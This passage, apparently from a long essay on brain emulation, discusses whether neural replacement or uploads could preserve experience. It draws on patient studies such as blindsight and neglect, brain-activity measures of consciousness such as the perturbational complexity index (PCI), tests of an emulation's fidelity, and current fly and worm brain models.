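These devices modulate a hippocampus that is still in place. Hampson's team wrote in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus and related regions. Berger and colleagues (2011) came closest to this in rats. In *A Cortical Neural Prosthesis for Restoring and Enhancing Memory*, they used a drug to disrupt signalling within the hippocampus, then restored much of the animals' memory by supplying the missing output from a model.

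Even a complete artificial hippocampus would be a poor test of whether silicon supports experience. The patient known as H.M. had most of his hippocampus removed on both sides in 1953. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories, but he could still see, hear and hold a conversation. If he could be conscious without most of his hippocampus, a patient with an artificial one could be conscious even if the implant contributed nothing to experience.

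As of early December 2026, no known device, on sale or in human trials, replaces brain tissue likely to generate experience. Implants that let paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech read signals from the cortex without replacing any of it. Supporters of gradual replacement can fairly say that electronics and neurons work together well, but neither they nor sceptics can cite a patient in whom artificial cortex has sustained experience or caused its loss.

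### Transplanted cells

Surgeons have replaced brain cells with other living cells. In Parkinson's disease, midbrain cells that supply the chemical messenger dopamine die, and movement becomes slow and stiff. In two trials published in *Nature* in 2025, surgeons implanted dopamine-producing cells grown from human stem cells.

*Phase I trial of hES cell-derived dopaminergic neurons for Parkinson's disease* (Tabar et al., 2025) treated 12 patients in the United States and Canada. Eighteen months later, the seven who had received the higher dose had improved by an average of 23 points on a standard movement scale while off medication. In Japan, *Phase I/II trial of iPS-cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson's disease* (Sawamoto et al., 2025) treated seven patients and assessed the benefits in six. Four of the six moved better off medication, and the average improvement was 9.5 points.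 Neither trial had a sham-surgery comparison group, so some of the improvement may be a placebo effect. However, brain scans in both trials showed signs of increased dopamine production, which expectation alone is unlikely to explain.

The surgeons put the new cells in the putamen, a deep forebrain structure that needs dopamine, rather than in the midbrain, where the old cells had died. The grafts therefore modulate surviving circuits instead of rebuilding the lost ones. They show that new human neurons can survive and function in an adult brain, but most theories of consciousness would not treat the cells that died as the basis of anyone's experience.

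Jean Hébert's plan to replace the neocortex in stages would go much further. If it succeeded, it would be the first procedure to replace a large amount of the tissue where many theories at least partly place experience. It could show whether a person's memories, character and reports stay continuous while most of their cortical cells are replaced, which would matter to people who think survival depends on keeping one's original neurons. It would also be a real case to which Weber's theory could apply, because each graft would have years to become part of a working brain before the next operation.

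Grafting neurons into a patient's brain would not help to decide between functionalism and biological naturalism. Grafted neurons are living cells, so a biological naturalist would expect them to support experience. A functionalist would expect the same if the grafts restored the right organisation. Success would therefore not favour either view. Failure would not either, because surgeons would first suspect poor wiring.

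A graft also differs from the perfect chips in Chalmers's argument, which would change the brain's material but keep its organisation. The graft is made of the right material, but at first it lacks the right organisation because young tissue arrives without the connections that the old tissue had built up over a lifetime. Functions would have to move elsewhere before each graft, so Hébert's patients would test whether a person can survive a slow reorganisation of the brain.

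### People who deny that they are blind

Chalmers's argument about Joe, the half-silicon patient, relies on the assumption that rational, attentive people are seldom badly wrong about their own experience. Some neurological patients seem to be wrong in this way. In 1899 the neurologist Gabriel Anton described patients who did not recognise their own blindness or deafness after brain damage. In what doctors now call Anton's syndrome, the blindness usually comes from damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. Patients may walk into furniture, describe things that are not there, and blame bad lighting for their mistakes.

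Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak (1995), in *Imagery without Perception*, studied a woman whose strokes had destroyed almost all of her primary visual cortex. She denied that she was blind, a condition called Anton's syndrome, and tests showed that she could still form visual mental images. The researchers suggested that she mistook these images for sight. If so, she did have visual experiences and was mistaken about their source. Anton's syndrome is therefore not a clear example of people believing they have visual experience when they have none.

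Chalmers accepts that such patients probably lack the experiences they claim, but he denies that they are like Joe. He says their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, and they might just as well believe that they are Napoleon. Joe makes sensible inferences, has no psychiatric disorder and does not invent stories to cover gaps.

A general breakdown in reasoning describes many patients with Anton's syndrome quite well, because confusion and poor memory are common among them, but it fits other kinds of unawareness less well. Bisiach and colleagues (1986), in *Unawareness of Disease Following Lesions of the Right Hemisphere*, found that some people denied being paralysed on one side but recognised that they had lost half their visual field, while others did the reverse. A general breakdown should affect both judgements. The pattern suggests that the brain monitors different abilities separately,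 and that damage can disable one monitor while leaving the person sensible about everything else.

Chalmers can reply that a broken monitor is still an impairment, and that Joe has none because he is a functional duplicate. This protects his principle but makes it less useful to a surgeon, because real chips would not be perfect duplicates. A faulty chip might damage both an experience and the patient's ability to notice its loss. A sensible conversation about basketball would not show that the monitor for vision was working.

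### Blindsight and neglect

In blindsight, the condition Neuralink's device is named after, people respond to things they say they cannot see. *Visual Capacity in the Hemianopic Field Following a Restricted Occipital Ablation* (Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues, 1974) describes a man known as D.B., who was blind on his left side after surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex. When the researchers made him guess, he could point towards lights on that side and tell an X from an O far more often than by chance, but he insisted that he saw nothing. *Intact Navigation Skills after Bilateral Loss of Striate Cortex* (de Gelder and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides but walked down a cluttered corridor without a cane and avoided every obstacle.

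These cases show that some visual processing can continue when the person reports no visual experience. That supports Schneider's worry that a silicon brain might process information "in the dark". But D.B. knew that something was missing and said so, which supports Schneider's expectation that people would notice if a replacement part removed some of their experience. His remaining visual abilities were also far weaker than normal sight, so he was not a functional duplicate of his former self.

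In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight patients have faint, unusual visual experiences but are too cautious to call them seeing. If he is right, rational people can deny experiences they are having. Researchers have found this dispute very hard to settle, even though the patients have human brains and are willing to answer questions for years.

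Patients with neglect, which usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, ignore things on their left. In *Unilateral Neglect of Representational Space*, Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978) asked two such patients from Milan to imagine facing the cathedral from its square and describe the view. They mostly named buildings on the right. When asked to imagine looking the other way from the cathedral steps, they named the buildings they had just left out and omitted those they had named before. Their memory of the square was complete, but they did not notice that they were describing only half of it at a time.

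In *Blindsight and Insight in Visuo-Spatial Neglect* (1988), Marshall and Halligan showed a woman two drawings of a house, one with flames coming from its left side. She said the houses were the same. When they asked which she would rather live in, she thought the question was silly, but usually chose the one that was not on fire.

People with neglect can often reason well about other subjects, so they are closer to Joe than people with Anton's syndrome are. But the disorder affects attention, and Chalmers's principle concerns people who are paying attention. It is also unclear whether the woman had no experience of the flames or had one that she could not attend to or describe.

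### Unnoticed loss in people who reason normally

The best examples of unnoticed loss come from ordinary eye disease. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually over many years, and often affects peripheral vision first. *How Does Glaucoma Look?* (Crabb et al., 2013) asked 50 patients with damaged visual fields to choose the picture that best matched what they saw. None chose the black tunnel or black patches that health leaflets often show. Over half chose a picture with blurred areas, and 13 were unaware of any loss. These patients did not have brain damage that would explain their mistake. *Hemianopic Anosognosia* (Celesia et al., 1997) found that well over half of 32 patients who had lost one side of their vision after brain damage did not realise it, although neglect or poor general cognition may have contributed in some.

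Healthy people can also miss a large change. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The Limits of Color Awareness during Active, Real-World Vision*, gave 160 people virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes while they looked around lifelike scenes. The headsets gradually removed the colour from everything except the area around each person's gaze. When less than 5 percent of the display was still in colour, almost a third noticed nothing wrong.

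So a rational person can fail to notice that they have lost much of their vision, at least when the loss is slow or peripheral. This undermines the claim that people would always notice their experience fading during gradual neuron replacement, which would also be slow.

These people differ from Joe because they fail to notice that something is missing, whereas Joe looks straight at a player's uniform and sincerely judges it to be vivid red when his experience is a dull pink. The participants in the headset study may also have had little experience of colour at the edges of their vision to begin with, and so lost less than the experiment suggests. Glaucoma patients can discover their mistake when an optician shows them small lights in different parts of the visual field and they fail to press a button for some of them. The same test would not reveal Joe's mistake, because he would press the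 button for every light.

No known patient has lost a vivid experience at the centre of attention while reasoning normally and keeping every related ability. Chalmers can count this as support for his principle, which he bases on the cases "with which we are familiar". But doctors discover a loss the patient hasn't noticed by finding something the patient can no longer do. A patient who lost an experience but kept every related ability would pass every test and have no complaint, so no doctor would have a reason to write up the case. The medical literature would therefore contain no such cases even if such patients existed.

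## Brain-activity measures of consciousness

Doctors also face the reverse problem when a patient may have experience but cannot show it. After a severe brain injury, someone in a vegetative state (also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome) opens their eyes but makes only reflex movements. Someone in a minimally conscious state occasionally does something purposeful. A person with locked-in syndrome is aware but may be able to move only their eyes. Researchers have developed measures of brain activity to help tell these conditions apart without relying on speech or movement. If such a measure worked on any brain, a project could use it to check an upload without trusting what the upload said.

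### Patients who cannot answer

Clinicians first look for signs of consciousness in a patient's behaviour. The standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, checks for 23 kinds of response, such as reactions to sounds and sights. Clinicians repeat it because a patient's responses come and go. NEJM Journal Watch reports that bedside examinations misdiagnose the vegetative state in as many as 40 percent of cases.

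In one test described by Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, clinicians ask a patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. The patient passes if their brain activity resembles that of healthy people following the same instruction. A pass is good evidence of consciousness in a human, but the patient is still giving a report, through a scanner instead of speech, so an upload could pass for the same reasons it could say it was conscious.

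In another test, which needs no deliberate response, clinicians play a series of sounds, break the pattern, and look for the P300, an electrical wave that normally appears when someone recognises an event. However, Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illuminating consciousness* that the wave can also occur without awareness.

### From a magnetic pulse to a number

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, measures how the brain reacts when researchers disturb it directly. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculated it in five steps:

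1. A coil held against the head delivers a magnetic pulse, which activates neurons in one patch of cortex. The researchers repeat this many times.
2. About 60 electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (the EEG) for 300 milliseconds after each pulse. The researchers average the recordings.
3. Software estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals. It fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
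4. A compression algorithm, from the same family as those that shrink computer files, counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild the table.
5. The researchers adjust this count for the size of the table and the share of 1s in it.

The last step uses the formula

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the table, and H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p the share of entries that are 1. For example, suppose a table has 1,024 entries and half of them are 1, so that H is 1. If the algorithm finds 50 patterns, the PCI is 50 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.49. If it finds 20, the PCI is about 0.20.

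The PCI is low if the pulse affects only a small area, because most of the table is then 0. It is also low if many areas respond in the same way, because one row describes them all. It is high only if the response spreads widely and differs between areas. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.51 when awake. During deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response and the PCI fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a slow wave across much of the sleeping brain, but the areas all responded in much the same way, and the PCI was still only 0.23.

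| Condition | Range of PCI values |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy (32 people) | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Partly sedated with propofol (6 people) | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Non-dreaming (NREM) sleep | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Deep sedation or general anaesthesia | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome (2 patients) | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19 to 0.31 |

Casali and colleagues also measured one person during a phase of sleep associated with vivid dreams. The PCI was 0.46, and the person reported a dream on waking. The result matters because a dreamer is conscious but hardly responds to the outside world.

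### The cut-off and its accuracy

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, and others later described what, if anything, they had experienced during sleep or anaesthesia. The group included people who were unresponsive under the anaesthetic ketamine but later reported dreamlike experiences. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions with 100 percent sensitivity and specificity.

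The researchers chose the cut-off to fit these 150 people, so the absence of errors probably overstates its accuracy a little. Even if they had fixed it in advance, no errors in 150 people would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2 percent. When they applied the cut-off to patients who could not communicate, 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious (94.7 percent) scored above it. So did 9 of the 43 in a vegetative state, which suggests that those 9 may have been conscious without showing it.

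In Moscow, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with the same cut-off in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*. They found high values in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones. They had later information about three of those four vegetative patients; one had become minimally conscious within six months, and the other two had not improved.

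These results are impressive for a measure that needs no cooperation from the patient. The full method is demanding, but *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) describes a faster version that uses fewer electrodes and has a sensitivity of 91.9 percent. Both versions depend on reports, because researchers learned which values accompany consciousness by asking people about their experiences. Applying those values to an unresponsive patient is reasonable because the patient's brain is of the same kind as the brains of the people who answered.

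### Hemispheres cut off from the world

Some children with severe epilepsy have an operation called hemispherotomy, in which surgeons disconnect a large part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, but leave it in place with its blood supply. The child remains conscious and can describe their experience, but can't say whether the disconnected tissue experiences anything. If it does, it would be what researchers call an "island of awareness".

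Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared EEGs recorded from ten such children before and after surgery, while they were awake. Surgeons disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers measured how quickly the strength of the EEG falls off from slow rhythms to fast ones, which changes when people lose consciousness. In all ten children, the EEG of the isolated cortex shifted towards slow rhythms after the operation. On average, its values lay between those of two stages of deeper sleep in a comparison group of 44 healthy children. The pattern was present in recordings made between about seven months and three years after surgery.

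Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex probably has little or no awareness, but they are cautious because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite prominent slow waves. However, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) reports brain scans showing that a network usually active during daydreaming survives the operation. This is weak evidence of awareness, since the same network can persist under general anaesthesia. Nobody has yet published a PCI measurement of an isolated hemisphere, which would be a useful further test.

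The other hemisphere had lost all its connections to the isolated one, yet its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the isolated hemisphere slowed mainly because it lost signals from deeper structures such as the thalamus and brainstem. During gradual replacement, untouched living cortex might fall into a sleep-like state if the parts replacing those structures failed to send the right signals.

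### The Cogitate experiments

PCI shows that certain brain responses accompany consciousness in people, but explaining why requires a theory. The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories against each other, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory (IIT). Supporters of both agreed in advance on the experiments and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results.

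The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each while watching for particular targets. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34. The pictures were easy to see, so the researchers could compare the theories' predictions about a clear experience of known duration.

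Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry information about the picture and show a burst of activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. IIT predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture lasted, with sustained synchrony between the visual areas there.

| Prediction | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
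|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the picture | Partly failed. Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects, but not reliably the direction a face was pointing | Passed. Activity at the back of the cortex carried both kinds of information |
| How activity changes over time | Failed. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end | Partly passed. Some areas stayed active throughout, but information about a face's direction faded after half a second |
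| How areas communicate | Mixed. The main planned measure gave no support, but a second measure found the predicted links | Failed. Links between visual areas were brief rather than sustained |

Neither theory did well enough to serve as a basis for certifying anything. IIT did better on the first two predictions, but the missing sustained synchrony was central to its account of how the brain produces a continuing experience. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the results reveal at least as much about the limits of the measurements as about the theories, and notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to continue testing the theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers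 can record from the brain more directly.

Ferrante and colleagues tested each theory's predictions about where and when activity occurs in a human brain, but not its mathematical or computational core, which is difficult to test directly. A workspace theorist could respond to the results by moving the workspace out of the prefrontal cortex and keeping the rest of the theory. But an upload need not have a physical prefrontal cortex, so only the core could be used to judge whether the upload is conscious. Even if the experiments had confirmed all of a theory's predictions, they would not have shown whether the theory applied to silicon. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper raises both problems: no theory is complete enough to justify trusting a measurement, and predictions that hold for human brains might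 not hold for machines.

### Two readings from one emulation

Technicians could measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI) of an emulation by applying a simulated pulse to its simulated cortex and calculating the resulting EEG. If the emulation is faithful, its PCI will match the original brain's, because the index depends only on activity that the emulation reproduces.

Much cruder models already show the same pattern as people. In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) built a model of the cortex with 68 regions, each described by a few equations for its neurons' average behaviour. They ran it 60 times in each simulated state, and the index was higher in simulated wakefulness than in simulated sleep or anaesthesia. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*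 (2025) used models based on healthy people and patients. As expected, a related index was highest in the models of healthy people, lower in those of minimally conscious patients and lowest in those of vegetative patients.

The 68-region model's index shows that the model captures something about how signals spread in a brain, but few people would conclude from it that the model wakes up and falls asleep. Researchers can also measure a value in living tissue that cannot report anything, as *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021) does with neurons grown in a dish. The 0.31 cut-off has no established meaning for the model or the tissue, because nobody has been able to compare their values with reports of experience.

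Technicians could also disturb the physical computer, perhaps by briefly changing the voltage in some of its circuits, and record how the effects spread through the chips. The result might be very different from the response to a simulated pulse, because error correction might remove the disturbance at once or the program might crash. Researchers would also have to decide whether to measure the recording in simulated or real time. If the computer took an hour to simulate one second, the 300 milliseconds after a simulated pulse would last 18 minutes. A recording of 300 real milliseconds would cover less than a tenth of a millisecond of simulated activity.

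Suppose a brain-activity measure gives the simulated brain a score of 0.55 and the hardware a score of 0.10. A functionalist who thinks the emulation has the right organisation would use the first score, because it describes that organisation. A supporter of IIT would use the second, because they think only the physical machine can have experience. A biological naturalist could dismiss both, since neither comes from living tissue. Choosing either score as the test therefore presupposes a view about what experience depends on.

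Data from people cannot show which number to use. In a person, the neurons that carry the brain's organisation are also its physical parts, so there is only one thing to measure.

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would not treat a high perturbational complexity index (PCI) in hardware as decisive evidence of consciousness. PCI is a practical proxy for the kind of integration that IIT describes, and researchers have tested it only in brains. A circuit designed to scramble data might score well by spreading a small disturbance widely and irregularly, yet lack the causal structure that IIT requires.

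### Extending tests beyond humans

Bayne and colleagues propose a way to extend tests without first choosing a theory. They call it the "iterative natural kind strategy". A natural kind is a group that reflects how nature is organised, as gold does. People once identified gold by its colour, weight and resistance to acid, and chemists later found the atomic structure that explains why these properties go together. The strategy treats consciousness in a similar way:

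1. Researchers start with every test that seems reasonably plausible, including PCI and command-following.
2. They apply the tests to the same subjects and see which results tend to agree.
3. They look for a mechanism that explains the agreement, and revise or drop the tests that don't fit.
4. They repeat the process with the improved set of tests.

Bayne and colleagues would first test for consciousness in difficult human cases, such as infants and unresponsive patients, and then in animals, AI systems and lab-grown brain tissue. Brown, Paul and Birch (2024) reply in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* that researchers should focus on animals.

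This is a sensible way to learn from tests that are individually unreliable. Bayne and colleagues stress that a test's specificity depends on the subject being tested, so command-following could be excellent evidence of consciousness in a patient but poor evidence in an AI system.

Agreement between tests would be especially hard to interpret in an emulation. Such agreement is informative when the results could have differed, but a faithful emulation would pass every functional test that the original person passed. Researchers would need to know whether the mechanism behind the agreement in humans and animals is a form of organisation or something about living tissue, but every human and animal they could study has both.

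Researchers can sometimes check a patient's test result later, because a patient who recovers may be able to confirm that they were conscious when their perturbational complexity index (PCI) was high. Nothing that happened to an upload later would provide a similar check unless people already trusted its reports.

The strategy could still help a project decide which emulations to reject. Suppose studies of many species traced the agreement to a process such as the brain's electric fields. An emulation without this process would then be a poor candidate for consciousness. One that included it would be a better candidate, though doubts about silicon would remain.

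### When part of the brain is artificial

During gradual replacement, surgeons could measure PCI after each operation and compare it with the patient's earlier values. A fall would be worth investigating, but it might reflect a problem with the measurement rather than a change in consciousness. The magnetic pulse activates neurons by inducing currents in them, and a chip might not react. Scalp electrodes pick up the electrical activity of neurons, and a chip that sent all the right signals might not produce a comparable field. Sinitsyn and colleagues avoided targeting damaged cortex because stimulating it directly produces no measurable EEG response. An artificial region might also produce no measurable response, even if it was working perfectly.

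To rule this out, engineers could add a mechanism that triggers the chips as the pulse would have triggered the neurons, and include the chips' recorded activity in the table. This would restore the index if the replacement preserved the brain's responses. It would also treat a chip's signals as equivalent to a neuron's, which a biological naturalist or a supporter of IIT might not accept.

If the index still fell after this correction, the surgeons would have good evidence that signals were no longer spreading through the brain as before. They could look for a faulty connection, or for living cortex that had started producing slow waves. A steady index would be less informative. Sinitsyn and colleagues found no significant difference in PCI between minimally conscious patients with more and less complex behaviour, and clinicians use the highest value from any stimulation site. A patient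 could probably lose colour vision, or have red and blue swapped, with no change in PCI.

The hardest case would be a patient who talks normally and says that nothing has changed, but whose corrected PCI has dropped to 0.20. No conscious person in the benchmark group of 150 scored below the cut-off, which would suggest that the patient was unconscious. But this also means that researchers set the cut-off without data from anyone who was awake and talking with such a low score. A functionalist could reasonably conclude that the index had stopped working for this kind of brain, while someone who doubted the chips could conclude that the patient's report was no longer reliable evidence of consciousness.

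## Measuring how faithful an emulation is

An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original brain and person on things that can be measured, such as whether its simulated neurons fire as the original ones did and whether it remembers the original person's wedding. Investigators can agree on these measurements even if they disagree about whether the upload is conscious. Low fidelity would undermine any functionalist case that the upload's experience is the same as the original person's, because that case depends on the brain's organisation having survived. Even high fidelity would not prove that the upload has experience.

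### Testing the network and the person

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose testing both the network of neurons and the person. To test the network, engineers would compare it with the brain on how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes, how closely their activity is correlated, and whether particular sequences of spikes recur. They would also stimulate the network and compare its responses with the brain's. Because no single measure captures all this, they would combine the measures into an overall score.

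To compare the upload with the original person, psychologists would use standard tests, such as redrawing a complex figure from memory or naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They would also test private memories and personal skills, such as playing an instrument. The upload should reproduce the person's weaknesses as well as their strengths, including conditions such as dyslexia.

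A person's scores also vary from day to day. Suppose a woman recalls between 12 and 16 words from a list of 20 on repeated memory tests. An upload that recalls 13 matches her, but one that recalls 19 doesn't, even though its score is better. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar standard for neural activity from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Under this standard, any difference between the emulation and the brain is acceptable if it is smaller than the brain's own variation between repeated trials. If scanning destroys the brain, researchers would have to measure this variation beforehand.

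Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. Researchers have no agreed list of tests, and they don't know which ones overlap, what is missing or which scores are good enough. An upload's personality might change simply because it has lost its body. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest testing the upload straight after the procedure, although early tests would miss faults that build up slowly. They assume that a faithful emulation would have sensations, so they don't offer their tests as evidence that it does.

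### How missed synapses could erase a memory

Software that traces neurons through brain images sometimes misses synapses. Linssen and Koene warn that because synapses probably store memories, these omissions could cause retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the upload.

A toy model shows how quickly the damage could grow. Suppose a man recalls a face only if five neurons fire in turn. Each neuron has ten relevant synapses and fires if at least eight of them are present. If the software misses each synapse independently with probability m, the chance that one neuron still fires is

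q = (1 − m)¹⁰ + 10m(1 − m)⁹ + 45m²(1 − m)⁸

and the chance that he recalls the face is q⁵.

| Synapses missed | Chance that each neuron fires | Chance of recalling the face |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 99 percent | 94 percent |
| 10 percent | 93 percent | 69 percent |
| 20 percent | 68 percent | 14 percent |

Real memories probably involve many more neurons, with enough redundancy to survive some losses. But the model shows that doubling the tracing errors can do much more than double the damage to memory. Tests of average firing rates might not reveal the damage, and the upload might not notice it either, since people are rarely aware of a memory they have lost completely.

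Errors can also arise when the model runs, because a computer advances a simulation in small time steps. If two neurons should fire at 10.2 and 10.8 milliseconds, a program that uses one-millisecond steps and records each spike at the end of its step will put both at 11 milliseconds. A third neuron that responds only to simultaneous signals will then fire when it should have stayed silent. According to Linssen and Koene, steps that are too large can make a whole network falsely synchronise. Engineers can detect this by rerunning the model with smaller steps, although halving the step typically doubles the computation. Missed synapses are harder to detect, because nobody has a perfect wiring diagram to compare with the traced one.

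### From worms to humans

No project has yet needed to test a human upload, but researchers have built models of smaller brains. The table shows how far this work had progressed by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in several individuals | About half | Crawl and move towards a chemical |
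| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80 percent, roughly once a second | Predict brain activity, reproduce a few behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Most of the brain's volume, but not every cell | Predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with few neurons fully checked | Up to a million, twice a second | Reproduce activity in patches of cortex |
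| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | About 100 with one probe | Run at full scale with estimated wiring |

### Why the worm's wiring diagram was not enough

Biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s nervous system in 1986, yet nobody has built a model that reproduces everything the worm does. One reason is that modellers also need to know how strongly neurons affect one another, which the diagram doesn't show. Researchers have made direct electrical recordings from only a few of the worm's neurons, so modellers have had to borrow some values from other species.

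Neurons in the worm also release chemicals that act outside synapses, so signals often take routes that the wiring diagram does not predict. Randi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by using light to activate neurons one at a time and recording the effects on others, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Other researchers have identified 461 pairings between the worm's signalling peptides and their receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included these peptides.

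As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The 1986 diagram combined images from several animals, so it does not describe the brain of any one worm.

The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl, but information flows only from its neurons to its body. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, also sends information from the body back to the neurons. Its 136 simulated neurons guide the body as it zigzags towards a chemical. The modellers adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity was correlated in the same way as in real worms. This match is weak evidence that the connections are right, because many different settings could produce the same correlations.

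Better scans may fill some of these gaps. In slices of mouse cortex, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, so researchers can use a detailed image to estimate how strong connections are as well as which neurons they link. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working out such rules in small animals, where researchers can check them against recordings, and then applying them to brains too large to record in full.

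### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The most successful whole-brain model so far relies almost entirely on wiring. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 127,000 fruit-fly neurons and about 50 million connections using a complete map of one female fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires and resets when it reaches a threshold.

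Shiu and colleagues copied the connections but had to make assumptions about almost everything else. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours from software predictions of which chemical it releases. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and it leaves out direct electrical connections and most slower chemical effects. They adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse, so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

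Shiu and colleagues then used the model to predict what would happen when they activated or silenced particular neurons, and compared these predictions with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 cases. It had only one adjustable number, so they could hardly have tuned it to fit so many results. This is good evidence that wiring explains much of how these circuits work, though the score is less impressive if a simple guess, such as "no response", would often have been right too.

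The tests mainly covered the circuits for feeding and antennal grooming, which biologists already knew well. They also compared a model built from one fly's wiring with the behaviour of other flies. The model therefore captures something flies have in common, whereas a person's upload would have to capture what makes that person's brain different from other people's.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, a video from the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking across sand, stopping to clean its antennae and eating a slice of banana. The company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, co-wrote the report and holds equity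 in Eon.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined together components that researchers had already published. These were Shiu and colleagues' brain model, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and a simulated body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
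2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain, and converts their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the simulated body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body, and Eon uses only a handful. The leg controllers had already been trained to imitate how real flies walk. Eon calls the visual model's activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

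In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, the non-profit where Linssen and Koene work, argues that the body hides the brain model's mistakes. A controller already able to produce walking movements can turn even a badly timed signal into a normal-looking step. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies argues that an emulation should be judged by how closely its internal activity matches a real fly's, not by whether it reaches the food.

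*The digital sphinx*, a paper by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton's team, makes a similar point. The team connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Shiu accepts in The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

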